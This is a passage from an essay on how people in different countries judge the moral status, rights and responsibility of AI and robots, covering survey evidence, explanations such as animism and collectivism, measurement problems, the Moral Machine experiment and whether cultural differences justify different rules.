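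The countries are a good test because they differ widely in religion, language and wealth. But the result describes the overall relationship across many entities, so robots could be an exception without changing it much. Sentience could also be the strongest predictor in both Italy and India, even if people in one country give a slightly sentient creature far more weight than people in the other.

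*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* cites several studies in which people's judgments of moral status, even for robots, depended strongly on whether they thought something had experiences. In the mine-train experiment, Japanese participants attributed more subjective experience to robots than Americans did. If people in both countries base moral status on experience, this difference could explain some of the extra care for robots in Japan.

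One result from the survey by Ikari and colleagues fits poorly with this explanation. People in Japan who were more inclined to see life or human qualities in objects showed more care for robots, but in the United States they showed slightly less. If perceiving a mind in something led to moral concern everywhere, the relationship should be positive in both countries. But the questions were about things like the sea and handmade objects, and someone can feel that a handmade bowl carries part of its maker's soul without thinking that a robot feels pain. A better test would ask the same people in both countries how much a particular robot can feel and how wrong it would be to hurt it.

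The countries in Jaeger and Bosten's study offer another test. The Collective Intelligence Project found that people in Arabic-speaking regions were far more likely than people in Southern Europe to deny that AI is conscious. If people in Saudi Arabia and Italy share the principle and that finding is roughly right, Italians should be noticeably more concerned than Saudis about mistreating AI. If both are equally concerned, either the finding is misleading or something other than sentience matters a lot.

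Which explanation is right matters in practice, because better evidence about whether machines feel could narrow a disagreement about beliefs. That evidence would help much less where people already agree about what a machine feels but disagree about whether its feelings should count.

### Respect, welfare and legal rights

Surveys can avoid the dispute over whether AI is sentient by asking people to assume that it is. If sentience were all that mattered, most people should be willing to protect such an AI. Sentience Institute asked about this in a nationally representative survey of 1,344 US adults in November 2026, using the same questions as in 2021.

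| US adults who agreed | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs should be treated with respect | 75% | 64% |
| Welfare standards should protect sentient AIs | 59% | 51% |
| Sentient AIs will harm people | 69% | 82% |

Support for legal rights was much lower, at 31%, and only 37% would include AI in humanity's "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests people take into account, as Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*. Respecting a machine may require only politeness, whereas a machine with legal rights might be able to stop its owner from doing something.

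Moral concern for AI fell over five years, while belief that present-day AI is sentient stayed about the same. The questions about respect and welfare were also about sentient AI, so people could answer without deciding whether AI can feel. The drop must have another cause, and fear is a plausible one, because many more people now expect sentient AI to be harmful. Jacy Reese Anthis, one of the researchers, told Gault that AI "is no longer just science fiction for people", and people may be less generous to a real AI that might take their jobs.

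The survey also found that 85% wanted AI to be subservient to humans and 69% supported a ban on developing sentient AI. People who hold these views may still care how AI is treated. Someone might support a ban because they think a sentient AI could suffer, and many respondents must have wanted AI to be both respected and subservient.

Other research also suggests that legal protection depends on more than the capacity to feel. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* reports a 2021 survey in which 1,061 Americans rated how much the law should protect various groups, from 0 to 100. Sentient AI, assumed to be able to feel pain, got only 50, while animals got 73 and the environment, which includes rivers and trees, got 85.

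Corporations scored even lower than sentient AI on protection, at 48. Yet 67% of respondents thought at least some corporations should be able to sue, while 35% thought the same of sentient AI. Americans are used to companies suing and being sued, and they can accept that without thinking a company has feelings. Legal rights can exist for people's convenience, whether or not the holder has moral standing.

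Schenk and Müller (2025), in *Earning Their Rights!*, use survey data from Switzerland to consider whether an AI's social impact, as well as its own properties, could be a basis for moral rights. If people think AI can earn rights by being useful, two countries that agree about what it feels could still disagree about its rights because they have had different experiences with the technology.

Americans are also more willing to give a sentient AI duties than rights. In May 2024, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* asked 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers about an AI that they were confident had subjective experience. A strong majority of each group thought it should be accountable for its actions and treat others well. More people agreed than disagreed that it deserved respect and legal protection, but support was lowest for political rights such as voting, for autonomy, and for claims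 to resources such as energy and maintenance.

When asked how confident they would have to be that an AI had subjective experience before granting it at least some moral consideration, the median member of the public answered 67% and the median AI researcher 65%. People who disagree about whether a chatbot deserves moral consideration may therefore still roughly agree on how confident they would need to be that it has subjective experience.

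### How much the question and the sample matter

Small changes in a survey can shift these results as much as a change of country might. In that May 2024 survey, 31% of the US public agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience, and 41% disagreed. Even among those who took a side, only 43% supported a ban. In Sentience Institute's representative survey later that year, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI. A researcher who had asked one question in the United States and the other in Japan could have reported a large cultural difference that did not exist.

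Survey results also depend on how participants are recruited. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, gave the same questions to a nationally representative sample of 1,099 Americans and to 1,510 recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The Prolific participants used AI more but showed less moral concern for it, and 11% of them thought that sentient AI already exists, compared with 17% of the national sample. Differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern, so adjusting for them would leave most of the gap in place.

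*Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* used Prolific participants, so its figures may somewhat understate how much Americans in general wanted to protect sentient AI in 2021. Karpus's team also recruited online, finding their Japanese participants on Yahoo! Crowdsourcing, and Jaeger and Bosten used the platform Toloka. If users of such platforms differ from the general public more in one country than in another, part of an apparent national difference may come from who signs up.

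There is much less evidence on attitudes to legal rights for robots outside the United States, and most of it is older. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* cites earlier surveys in which, as in the United States, only a minority of people in Japan, China and Thailand favoured any such rights. This was the case even in Japan, where people seem more reluctant to mistreat a robot. The surveys predate today's chatbots, and attitudes may have changed since.

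## What explains the national differences, and how far the data can be trusted

Japanese participants were less willing than Americans to exploit a cooperative AI, and they objected more to people shooting at robots. A popular explanation is that Japan's religious traditions never drew a sharp line between people and things. Other proposed explanations include belief in human uniqueness, collectivism, familiarity with robots, fiction, government promotion, income and political regime. Most of these are theories of why people like or accept machines, and someone can like a machine without having a view on whom to blame when it goes wrong.

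### Animist and Buddhist traditions

Animism is the belief that things such as mountains, rivers or tools can have a life or spirit. Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, make a strong case that it shapes attitudes to machines. They think early societies in both East and West may have been animist, and that their traditions diverged over the last 3,000 years. Shinto, which more than 80% of Japanese people practise in some form, holds that *kami*, or divinity, lives in seas, mountains and flowers. Buddhism, on their account, also stresses that humans share the world with other spirits. Medieval Christians instead ranked everything in a "great chain of being", from rocks up through plants, animals and humans to angels and God. A robot fits easily into a world full of spirits, but in the Christian ranking it is a low-ranked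 object that behaves like a much higher being.

This history can matter even if people no longer believe in spirits. Yam and colleagues cite evidence that people in regions of China that historically grew rice still think differently from people in regions that grew wheat. Some Japanese customs also suggest the old beliefs still have influence. A robot called Mindar delivers sermons at a 400-year-old temple in Kyoto, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues mention Buddhist funerals for Sony's robot dogs.

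If this account is right, East Asians should be more animist than Westerners, but the evidence for that is weak. Ikari and colleagues found no significant difference in animism between Japanese and American participants. They may have missed some of the difference, because they left out questions about divinity in nature that they considered too closely tied to Shinto. *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* reports a survey that did ask about spirits living in the sea and the mountains. The 153 participants in Japan and South Korea scored higher on animism than the 160 in Germany and the United States, but the difference accounted for only about 1% of the variation between individuals.

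The attitudes to robots that go with animism seem to differ across cultures more than the level of animism does. In Ikari's data, more animist people cared more about robots in Japan and slightly less in the United States. In the four-country survey, more animist East Asians were more inclined to explain a robot's behaviour by its thoughts and interests, while more animist Westerners were more inclined to picture the robot as close to human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* takes this to suggest that culture affects how people come to anthropomorphise. Perhaps Japanese tradition makes it easier to apply animist ideas to machines, without making people more animist overall. This version of the theory fits the data better but is harder to refute, since it doesn't predict that animism scores will differ.

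### Belief in human uniqueness

The other half of the religious explanation is that Christianity, Judaism and Islam give humans a special place in creation, which may lead people in the West to see machines as outsiders or rivals. If so, Americans should be more anthropocentric than Japanese people and therefore care less about robots. Ikari and colleagues found that Americans did score higher on anthropocentrism, which they call the main driver of the difference between the countries.

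To show that a belief explains a national difference in judgment, researchers need evidence that the country affects the belief and that the belief affects the judgment, which is called mediation. It isn't enough that the countries differ in both. At a minimum, people within each country who hold the belief more strongly should also judge differently, and the gap between the countries should shrink when researchers compare people with the same level of belief.

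Anthropocentrism may explain part of the gap in care for robots, but a rough calculation leaves most of it unexplained. The American average for anthropocentrism was about 0.34 standard deviations above the Japanese one. Among Americans, a score one standard deviation higher went with 0.22 standard deviations less care for robots. Multiplying the two gives 0.07, about a seventh of the 0.54 gap in care. The link was weaker among Japanese respondents, so using their figure would explain even less. It is also uncertain which causes which, since disliking the idea of caring for robots could make people insist more on human superiority.

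The religious explanation fits the data less well outside Japan and the United States. In the ten-country study by Schimmelpfennig's team, people in Brazil, Mexico, Egypt, Indonesia and Nigeria found the chatbot more humanlike than people in Japan did. Almost everyone in those five countries is Christian or Muslim. If belief in human uniqueness were the main influence, they should have given some of the lowest ratings.

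### The image of a robot-loving Japan

Some historians and anthropologists doubt that Japan's friendliness to robots is ancient. Šabanović (2014), in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'*, calls it an invented tradition, a modern idea that people present as inherited. Popular Japanese images of robots in the 1930s showed threatening machines arriving from abroad. Today's robot makers like to trace their work to *karakuri ningyo*, mechanical dolls from the Edo period (1600–1867). But the dolls had become fairly obscure by the 1960s, when people revived them to rebut the claim that Japan's technology depended on foreign inventions.

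The government and industry had reasons to encourage the friendlier image. Šabanović describes the 2005 World Expo in Aichi, where over 22 million visitors could see about a hundred robots cleaning, giving directions and minding children. The economy ministry wanted "partner robots" to become a major industry, and the organisers displayed the old dolls at the entrance to the robot pavilion. A Japan Society review of a book by the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson describes a similar use of robots under Prime Minister Shinzo Abe, who envisioned robots providing care and companionship in an ageing country. Robertson calls this "advanced technology in the service of traditionalism", because it reinforced conservative ideas about the family.

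Zhang (2023) argues in *How Does Culture Travel?* that the state, roboticists and consumers together built the idea of a uniquely Japanese lineage of robots, and that culture is better seen as people's interpretations than as a fixed fact about a country. The robots' intended users may have had little say in this. *Staging the Robot*, based on 14 months of fieldwork in Japanese and British robotics laboratories in 2022 and 2023, finds that official and media accounts of care robots often overlook these users' views.

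Animism was not enough on its own to make people see robots as friendly, because Shinto was already there in the 1930s, when the robots in popular culture were menacing. But the promotion may have worked because it drew on animist beliefs people already held. Yam and colleagues suggest something like this about Japanese fiction, in which Astro Boy fights evil and the robot cat Doraemon lives happily with a family, while Hollywood produced *Terminator*.

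Earlier findings are also much less consistent than the stereotype suggests. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) reviews research in which Japanese participants worried more about the social impact of robots than American and Dutch participants did, and accepted and trusted robots less than Germans did. Japanese participants were more positive than British participants in one study and more negative in another.

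Some of the apparent warmth toward robots may exist mainly in what people say. An Implicit Association Test measures whether people sort pictures and words faster when, for example, "robot" shares a key with "bad" than when it shares one with "good". MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, gave such a test to staff at a Japanese and an American university. The Japanese staff had far more experience with robots, but both groups associated humans more strongly than robots with pleasant things. Diana and colleagues found that Japanese participants were more positive about robots than Dutch participants in a questionnaire, but the groups did not differ in the association test, where both moderately preferred humans.

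The stereotype that the Japanese love robots may produce some of its own evidence. Diana and colleagues note that people who are unsure of their attitudes may give the most popular view, and many people in Japan have heard the stereotype. The speed tests don't settle the matter, because they measure quick associations with good and bad, and two people with the same associations might still judge a robot's mistake differently.

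Recent surveys about AI fit the stereotype even less well. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan*, published in March 2026, discusses an Ipsos survey of 32 countries in which Japanese respondents were about as pessimistic as people in several Western countries and much more pessimistic than people elsewhere in Asia. The article suggests three causes: a bleak economic outlook, low trust in institutions, and little experience of using AI. About 19% of Japanese employees used AI at work, compared with 30–55% in the other countries with comparable data. None of these causes involves a belief in spirits. The pessimism is also consistent with Japan's low fear of AI in the survey about jobs, since people who expect little from a technology have less reason to fear it.

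### Familiarity with robots

People may get used to machines, in which case people in countries with more robots should view them more warmly. Some studies fit this. Yam and colleagues cite one in which Germans liked and trusted social robots less than Chinese and Korean participants did, and another in which Spanish parents were more negative about teaching robots than Korean and Japanese parents were.

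Other results do not fit the explanation that exposure accounts for the differences. Ikari's American and Japanese participants reported similar exposure to robots but differed in how much they cared about them. In the ten-country study, heavy users of AI did not find the chatbot significantly more humanlike than light users did. Yam and colleagues also describe a study in which Japanese participants had seen more robots in the media than Europeans but had met fewer in person, and were no more positive about them.

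The results may be mixed partly because experience teaches people what robots can't do. Diana and colleagues mention this as a possible source of Japanese concerns. The explanation is plausible, but if familiarity can make people either more or less favorable toward robots, it fits almost any result. A better theory would predict which experiences have which effect. For instance, people who have often seen a robot fail might blame its maker more readily because they expect the maker to have known about the problem.

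### Collectivism

One explanation for the national differences is that collectivist cultures give more weight to the group, while individualist cultures give more weight to the person. It makes the clearest predictions about blame of all the explanations. The best evidence for it comes from the school and factory stories, in which Japanese students held organisations and their leaders more responsible than American students did.

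Collectivism explains differences over machines less well. A personalised AI model restored as much credit to a Singaporean writer as to an American one, although collectivism would predict that Singapore resembles China more than the United States. Yam and colleagues suggest instead that people in Asia may think of a machine in terms of its relationships, for example as helping customers but harming workers, while Westerners consider it in isolation and so see a threat. They acknowledge that most of the mechanisms they propose are untested.

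### Income and political regime

Japan and the United States are both rich democracies, so income and type of government can explain little of the difference between them. Both factors may matter more in comparisons across a wider range of countries. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, analysed a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries. People in emerging economies were more accepting of AI, as were people in less democratic countries. A country's democracy score on its own accounted for 49% of the variation in acceptance between countries.

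Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who live with opaque decisions by officials may get used to them and so object less to opaque decisions by machines. People may also learn to defer to authority, or come to defend the system they live under. The pattern held when Kiss and Rosa-García used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, so it is less likely to result from AI's own effects on politics. It also largely held when they accounted for collectivism.

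The size of the link is much less certain. Also controlling for income, education, age, sex and knowledge of AI reduced the link with acceptance to about a third of its original size, and the link with trust was no longer statistically significant. That analysis used 11 explanatory factors for only 47 countries, and many of the factors rise and fall together. Adding democracy to a simple comparison of emerging and advanced economies reduced the gap in acceptance by 35–40%, so part of the apparent effect of income could come from politics, or the reverse. Survey respondents did not judge any cases of harm, so the results can't show whether citizens of authoritarian states blame machines less.

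Having few countries is an even bigger problem for the ten-country study, in which people in countries culturally further from the United States tended to find the chatbot more humanlike. The study measures cultural distance by how differently people in two countries answer questions about their values and beliefs. With only one data point per country, the correlation of 0.52 (p = 0.127) is very imprecise. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.16, a slight tendency in the opposite direction, to 0.87, a very strong relationship.

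Even a precise correlation wouldn't identify the cause. The four countries with lower ratings (the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea) are the richest of the ten and score highest on the usual measures of democracy. Japan and South Korea are culturally far from the United States, so their low ratings fit an explanation based on income or democracy better than one based on cultural distance. But with only ten countries, some other factor will often match such a grouping by chance.

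### Whether the answers mean the same thing

All these comparisons are valid only if participants in different countries answered the same question. Translation can change the question even when every word is correct. The Japanese word *sekinin* can mean fault, duty or liability, and a company president may "take *sekinin*" by resigning over something that other people did. Japanese students who held a new principal somewhat responsible for an earlier case of food poisoning may have had this broader idea in mind. "Conscious" poses a similar problem. In Spanish, for example, *conciencia* can mean either consciousness or conscience.

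One item in the animism questionnaire asked whether people could accept that a god lives in the sea. *Different models of anthropomorphism* changed "God" to "Spirit" because the original might not suit atheists or people from traditions with many gods or none. The change is sensible, but some people will accept a spirit in the sea and not a god, so the new scores are hard to compare with scores from the original version.

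A questionnaire has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying attitude tend to give the same answers whichever country they live in. The survey by Ikari and colleagues shows how this can fail. They measured religious belief and how often people visited a church, temple or shrine, and planned to combine the two into one religiosity score if they were closely related. The correlation was 0.43 in the United States but only 0.15 in Japan, where people may also visit shrines to sightsee or because others expect it. A combined score could have made a Japanese sightseer look as religious as a moderately devout American, so the researchers kept the two measures separate.

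Formal tests can check whether survey answers are comparable across countries. They check whether answers to related questions go together in the same way in each country, and whether people with the same attitude give the same average answer to each question, whichever country they live in. If the answers pass the first check but not the second, researchers can still compare how strongly two attitudes are related, but not which country has more of either. The tests need several questions about the same attitude, so researchers can't use them when a study has only a single rating of how conscious a chatbot is or how responsible a pilot is.

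People also use rating scales differently, with some readily choosing the ends and others staying near the middle. Comparing ratings of a human and a robot does not remove this effect. In the following invented example, people in both countries hold the same opinions, but those in Country B give ratings only half as far from the midpoint of 4.

| | Blame for human (1–7) | Blame for robot (1–7) | Human minus robot |
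|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Country B | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1 |

People in one country may seem to distinguish twice as sharply between humans and robots as people in another only because the second group avoids the ends of the rating scale. This habit can shrink the gap between two ratings but can't reverse it, so findings that show a reversal are more convincing. For example, Chinese participants expected to enjoy a chatbot's company more than a stranger's, while Americans expected the opposite. The games in which people could exploit an AI also avoid the problem, because they recorded choices about real money instead of ratings.

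Another habit among survey respondents is to agree with whatever statement they are given. Some of the people in Arabic-speaking regions who agreed that AI is not conscious might also have agreed with the opposite statement. Giving each version to a different group would show how many.

### Who answers, and when

Online surveys miss people who are offline, and those who take part are often unusual in other ways. Schimmelpfennig's team describe their samples as nationally representative, but the Indian participants answered in Hindi and the Nigerians in English, which leaves out many people in both countries. The team also excluded 481 of roughly 1,580 respondents, mostly for failing an attention check. Such checks improve the data but may remove more people in countries where online surveys are less familiar. In the Dutch and Japanese study, 56% of the Dutch recruits completed both the questionnaire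 and the speed test, compared with 42% of the Japanese recruits. If people who liked robots were more likely to finish, that alone could make Japan look warmer toward robots.

Even good samples would show a lot of disagreement within each country. In the ten-country study, whether people lived in the higher-rating or lower-rating group of countries accounts for only about 7% of the variation in how humanlike they found the chatbot. The difference between Japan and the United States accounts for about the same share of the variation in care for robots. Age may matter nearly as much as country. The published estimates from the ten-country study imply that ratings peak in people's late forties, at roughly half a point above those of 20-year-olds. The gap between the two groups of countries was 0.69 points.

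Much of the world is barely represented in the data. The ten-country study included only 100 people each from Egypt, Nigeria, Mexico and Brazil, and they rated a chatbot but did not judge any harm it had done. The experiments on the runaway train, the war crime, AI-written text and driverless cars had no African, Arab or Latin American samples. Yam and colleagues add that most research on "the East" comes from its richer economies, although about a third of humanity lives in South and Southeast Asia.

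Opinions also change while researchers analyse them. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues collected their first set of ratings between August and October 2024, using a version of GPT-4o from that August. The data on acceptance in 47 countries come from the following winter. A change as large as the recent fall in Americans' support for treating sentient AI with respect could reverse the ranking of two countries if researchers surveyed them a few years apart.

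### A study that could separate the causes

Researchers could start by comparing religious groups within a single country. South Korea has millions of Buddhists and millions of Christians who share a language, a legal system, a government and much the same technology. If religious tradition explains why Japan and the United States differ, Korean Buddhists should care more about robots than Korean Christians of similar age, education and income. If they don't, the explanation is probably something Koreans of both religions share.

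A comparison between countries should include some where the proposed causes don't occur together, such as rich non-democracies and poorer democracies. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.52 would require about 27 countries. In each country, 350 people would read about a human and another 350 about an AI, which is enough to detect a modest difference in pattern. The total would be about 19,000 people, fewer than half as many as in the survey that Kiss and Rosa-García used.

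Participants would answer several questions about blame and also judge a few ordinary cases, such as a driver who hits a cyclist while texting, to show how they use the scale. Researchers would ask about animism, human uniqueness and trust in institutions some weeks earlier, so that judging the robot could not influence those answers. They could also randomly assign bilingual people to answer in one language or the other, which would show how much of any national gap comes from the wording.

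Researchers can manipulate some of the causes in experiments, for example by lending people a robot for a month or giving them stories about friendly or hostile machines. They can't randomly assign people a childhood religion or a government, but studying migrants offers a partial substitute. If upbringing explains why East Asian students born in Canada looked forward to chatbots less than those born abroad, people who moved at 15 should judge machines more like people in the country they left than people who moved at 3 do.

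## Whether differences in judgment justify different rules

Even if better studies confirm that people in Japan hold a company's current leaders more responsible than Americans do, and object more when somebody mistreats a robot, those findings would only describe how people judge. Surveys alone can't establish whether Japan and the United States should have different rules for machines.

One argument for different rules goes like this:

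- **Premise 1.** Societies judge the responsibility of machines differently.
- **Premise 2.** Rules for machines are legitimate only if the people living under them can accept them.
- **Premise 3.** What people can accept follows from how they judge responsibility.
- **Conclusion.** So the rules should differ between societies.

The idea of having different rules for different cultures is appealing partly because people worry about whose values a single set of rules would reflect. *Culture in the Code* (2026) argues that aligning AI with "human" values often means aligning it with Western ones. A Californian company that wrote one set of rules for everybody could spread Californian ideas about blame without noticing.

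### Testing the premises

The evidence for Premise 1 is good for some judgments and poor for others. Japanese students held a new school principal more responsible for an earlier food poisoning than American students did. But Americans, Germans and Japanese people all held a human pilot more responsible than an AI for bombing surrendering soldiers. Opinions about machines also vary a lot within each country, so a national rule would suit many people badly, but that is true of most laws. A few real differences between cultures are enough to begin the argument, though anyone who proposes a local rule still has to say which judgment it rests on and show that this judgment varies between cultures.

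Premise 2 is harder to assess because "can accept" has two meanings. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) uses a sociological meaning, in which power is legitimate if the public recognises it as justified. Its main example is social media companies. Their services were useful, but many users never recognised their authority to decide what people may say, and there was a backlash. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) evaluates written principles for AI by a more demanding standard, taken from the philosopher John Rawls, that a constitution must be acceptable to everyone it has authority over.

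Under the sociological version, an unjust rule would count as legitimate even if people accept it only because they have never known anything better. Rawls's version avoids this problem by asking what people could accept while treating one another as free and equal, but a survey of what they actually think can't settle that question. The argument for local rules may depend on using "can accept" in both senses, since Premise 2 is more convincing in Rawls's sense and Premise 3 is more convincing if the phrase just means "would in fact put up with".

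Even on that reading, Premise 3 is doubtful. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) describes an earlier study in which 76% of participants said they would prefer self-driving cars to save the most lives in a crash. Yet participants were less willing to buy a car that might sacrifice them than one that protected them and their families, with median ratings of 19 and 50 on a scale from 1 to 100.

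People also put up with rules they disagree with. Savulescu and his co-authors point out that a law without public support can still be legitimate in a democracy if the public had a part in making it, for instance by electing the legislature. They add that public support counts in a policy's favour. That seems right, but it is one reason among several.

People in two countries can judge responsibility differently and still accept the same rule. Suppose a delivery robot injures somebody. People in Country A would accept a public explanation from the robot's maker, or from the maker and the operator together. People in Country B would accept one from the operator, or from both together. A single rule requiring a joint explanation would satisfy everyone. Differences in judgment therefore justify different rules only if no single rule is acceptable everywhere, and none of the experiments on blame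 tested that.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives three reasons why matching AI to each society's own principles has limits. Some practices are oppressive even though most people in a society support them. Decent societies with different principles can still come into conflict with each other. And AI may be hard to divide by country, just as the internet kept its basic protocols despite governments' efforts to localise it. The first two reasons have not weakened since 2020, but the third probably has, because a company can now change how its chatbot behaves in one country by giving it a page of written instructions.

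### The Moral Machine experiment

The Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016, was the largest attempt to find out what different societies want from a machine. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma showed a self-driving car about to kill somebody, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

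The dilemmas varied nine factors, such as the victims' ages, their number, and whether they were crossing legally. Visitors most strongly preferred to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for the young than for the old, so when visitors had to choose between the two, they spared the young about three times in four. They also preferred, less strongly, to spare women over men, fit people over large people, and executives over homeless people.

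Awad and his co-authors then grouped the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were. They found three clusters:

- a Western cluster of North America and much of Europe
- an Eastern cluster that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia
- a Southern cluster of Latin America, France and some places with French influence

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where visitors also had unusually strong preferences for sparing women and fit people. People in countries with more economic inequality tended to favour high-status characters more (a correlation of 0.41).

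These are mostly differences in how strongly people hold a shared preference. A car has to do one thing or the other, so strength matters only when two preferences conflict. Suppose the car must hit either a child crossing against the signal or an old man crossing legally. Worldwide, age counted for more than legality, so a programmer who followed the worldwide averages would save the child. Savulescu and colleagues note that legality counted for more than age in the Eastern cluster, so a programmer who followed the averages there would save the old man. Local rules taken straight from the data would differ in roughly this way.

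At least one project already uses the data as a local standard. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) applies the scores of 117 countries to robots that run on language models and must decide whom to help when they can't help everyone. It rescales the scores for each preference so that the country with the weakest preference gets 0 and the country with the strongest gets 1. This makes countries easy to compare, but the scores are also easy to misread, because people in a country that scores 0 for saving more lives may still want to save more lives, just less strongly than people elsewhere.

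### Whether such votes should guide policy

In 2017, before Awad's team published its results, the German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving rejected one of the strongest preferences the team would report, sparing the young over the old. Rule 7 of the commission's 20 rules puts human life above animals and property, which most Moral Machine visitors would support. But Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It allows general programming to reduce the number of injuries, but forbids weighing one victim against another.

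Germany's own rule came from an appointed commission, not from public opinion. The commission reasoned its way to a principle of equal treatment that conflicts with what most visitors to the website wanted. Awad and his co-authors do not say that governments must follow such preferences, but they warn that a government that refuses to favour children will have to explain why and should expect a backlash when a car kills a child to save an adult.

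Some critics thought the data should have no influence. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) titled their letter to *Nature* *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. In *The Immoral Machine*, Harris (2019) accused the researchers of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about what autonomous vehicles can do and the nature of morality and law.

Critics often complain that the website recorded prejudice. Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, argues that it also invited prejudice, because a visitor choosing between a doctor and a homeless person has only their status to go on. Visitors could not choose by race or religion. Savulescu and colleagues think many would have favoured their own group if they could, and nobody would propose building that preference into a car. Designers should ignore preferences based on race, and basing a preference on wealth instead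 does not by itself make it a good guide.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes the more general point that what people in a region prefer is a fact about them, and it doesn't follow that a car ought to act on it. This is a decisive objection to anyone who treats a vote as proof of what is right. It is less of a problem for someone who only predicts that the public will reject cars whose behaviour it finds repugnant.

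Jaques's most original objection is that an algorithm is a policy, whereas the website asked about single accidents. Saving a baby instead of an elderly person may look reasonable in one crash. But a policy of sparing the young, Jaques argues, would make a supermarket car park deadly for the old, because every car would swerve away from children and towards elderly people. Similarly, letting cars give less weight to jaywalkers amounts to a death penalty for jaywalking. Someone who thinks about policies may also look for other solutions, such as guardrails and better crossings.

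The car-park example exaggerates, because such a rule would apply only when a car could not avoid hitting somebody, and a car that drove slowly enough would seldom be in that position. But the underlying point still holds, and it applies to blame as well. Somebody who reads about one accident and holds the passenger responsible has not considered what would happen if every passenger in a driverless taxi were held responsible for its crashes. People might stop using the taxis, and the company might have less reason to make them safer.

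*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines a further problem, which comes from averaging. One proposal was to average everyone's preferences and have the car choose the option with the highest score. Suppose 70% of a country's people give 3 points to saving a child and 2 to saving a law-abiding pedestrian, while the other 30% do the opposite. The child averages 2.7 and the pedestrian 2.3, so the car always saves the child. It follows the minority's preference in none of these accidents, rather than in 30% of them. A national rule can therefore override the preferences of a minority within a country, as a global rule overrides those of a whole country.

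### Facts, values and conventions

The critics' objections apply to some local rules more than others, because people may judge a machine differently for different reasons. They may disagree about facts, such as whether the machine feels anything. They may agree on the facts but hold different values, for example about whether leaders should answer for harm they did not cause. Or they may only have different conventions, such as those for apologising.

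A factual disagreement is a weak reason for a local rule. Suppose Italy wanted to ban people from deleting companion chatbots because Italians believed that the chatbots suffered, while Egyptians believed they did not. If the chatbot runs on the same software in both countries, it can't suffer in Milan and not in Cairo, so one population is wrong. Both countries should look at the same evidence. If that evidence is inconclusive, they may still differ over how much to restrict users as a precaution, but that is a disagreement about values.

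However, false beliefs can have real effects, and rules can respond to those effects. Some owners of Sony's robot dogs have held Buddhist funerals for them. Where many people grieve for robots, that grief could make it sensible to require a company to give owners notice before shutting one down, even if the robots feel nothing. One test of any proposed rule is whether it would still have a point if the belief behind it were false. The ban on deleting chatbots would mostly fail this test.

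A judgment that people share across cultures can still rest on a factual mistake. People in both China and South Korea seem to hold passengers in driverless taxis responsible partly because they expect passengers to foresee a crash. If passengers can't foresee one, a rule that penalised them would be a bad rule in both countries.

Whether a machine chooses is only partly a factual question, because two people can agree about how it responds to reasons and still disagree about whether to call that choosing. More evidence about its behaviour would not settle their disagreement, but it would show them how much warnings and corrections can change what the machine does.

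The case of the new principal better supports a local rule. Japanese students who held the new principal somewhat responsible may have understood the story but thought that whoever leads an institution should answer for its past, while many Americans think that only people at fault should. A country could reasonably expect the head of an AI company to apologise or take a pay cut over an accident under a predecessor. Executives know the terms when they take the job, the burden is modest, and the custom gives victims someone to face.

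This justification does not extend to imprisoning an innocent executive, blaming a junior engineer who never agreed to represent the company, or building a car that spares executives before homeless people. The preference for sparing executives also reflects a value, and it is stronger in some countries than in others, but the homeless person did not agree to the arrangement and could die because of it. Whether a difference in values justifies different rules depends mainly on who bears the burden and whether they could reasonably accept it.

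Different rules are easiest to justify when cultures differ only in their conventions. What counts as an apology depends on local practice, so a company that apologised the same way everywhere would fail to apologise in some places. If customers in one country expect a letter from a manager and customers in another expect a quick refund and a brief "sorry", the company should do what each group expects. This difference doesn't harm anyone's basic interests, just as it harms nobody that some countries drive on the left.

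But conventions can convey facts and values. An apology may sound like an admission of fault in one place and only like sympathy in another. A company could exploit this by apologizing in polished language that leaves the customer unsure who made the mistake. The wording can vary, but customers everywhere should learn what happened and what the company will do about it.

### How much a common standard should settle

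Those limits on local rules need a justification that explains why a society may decide how executives apologise but not whose life a car should save. A relativist would deny that there are such limits. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) describes moral relativism as the view that the truth of a moral judgment depends on a context, such as a culture or even a person's attitudes. It also mentions the common criticism that relativism gives no way to decide between conflicting moral systems. That problem would arise, for example, if a Chinese-made taxi carrying a Brazilian passenger crashed in Germany.

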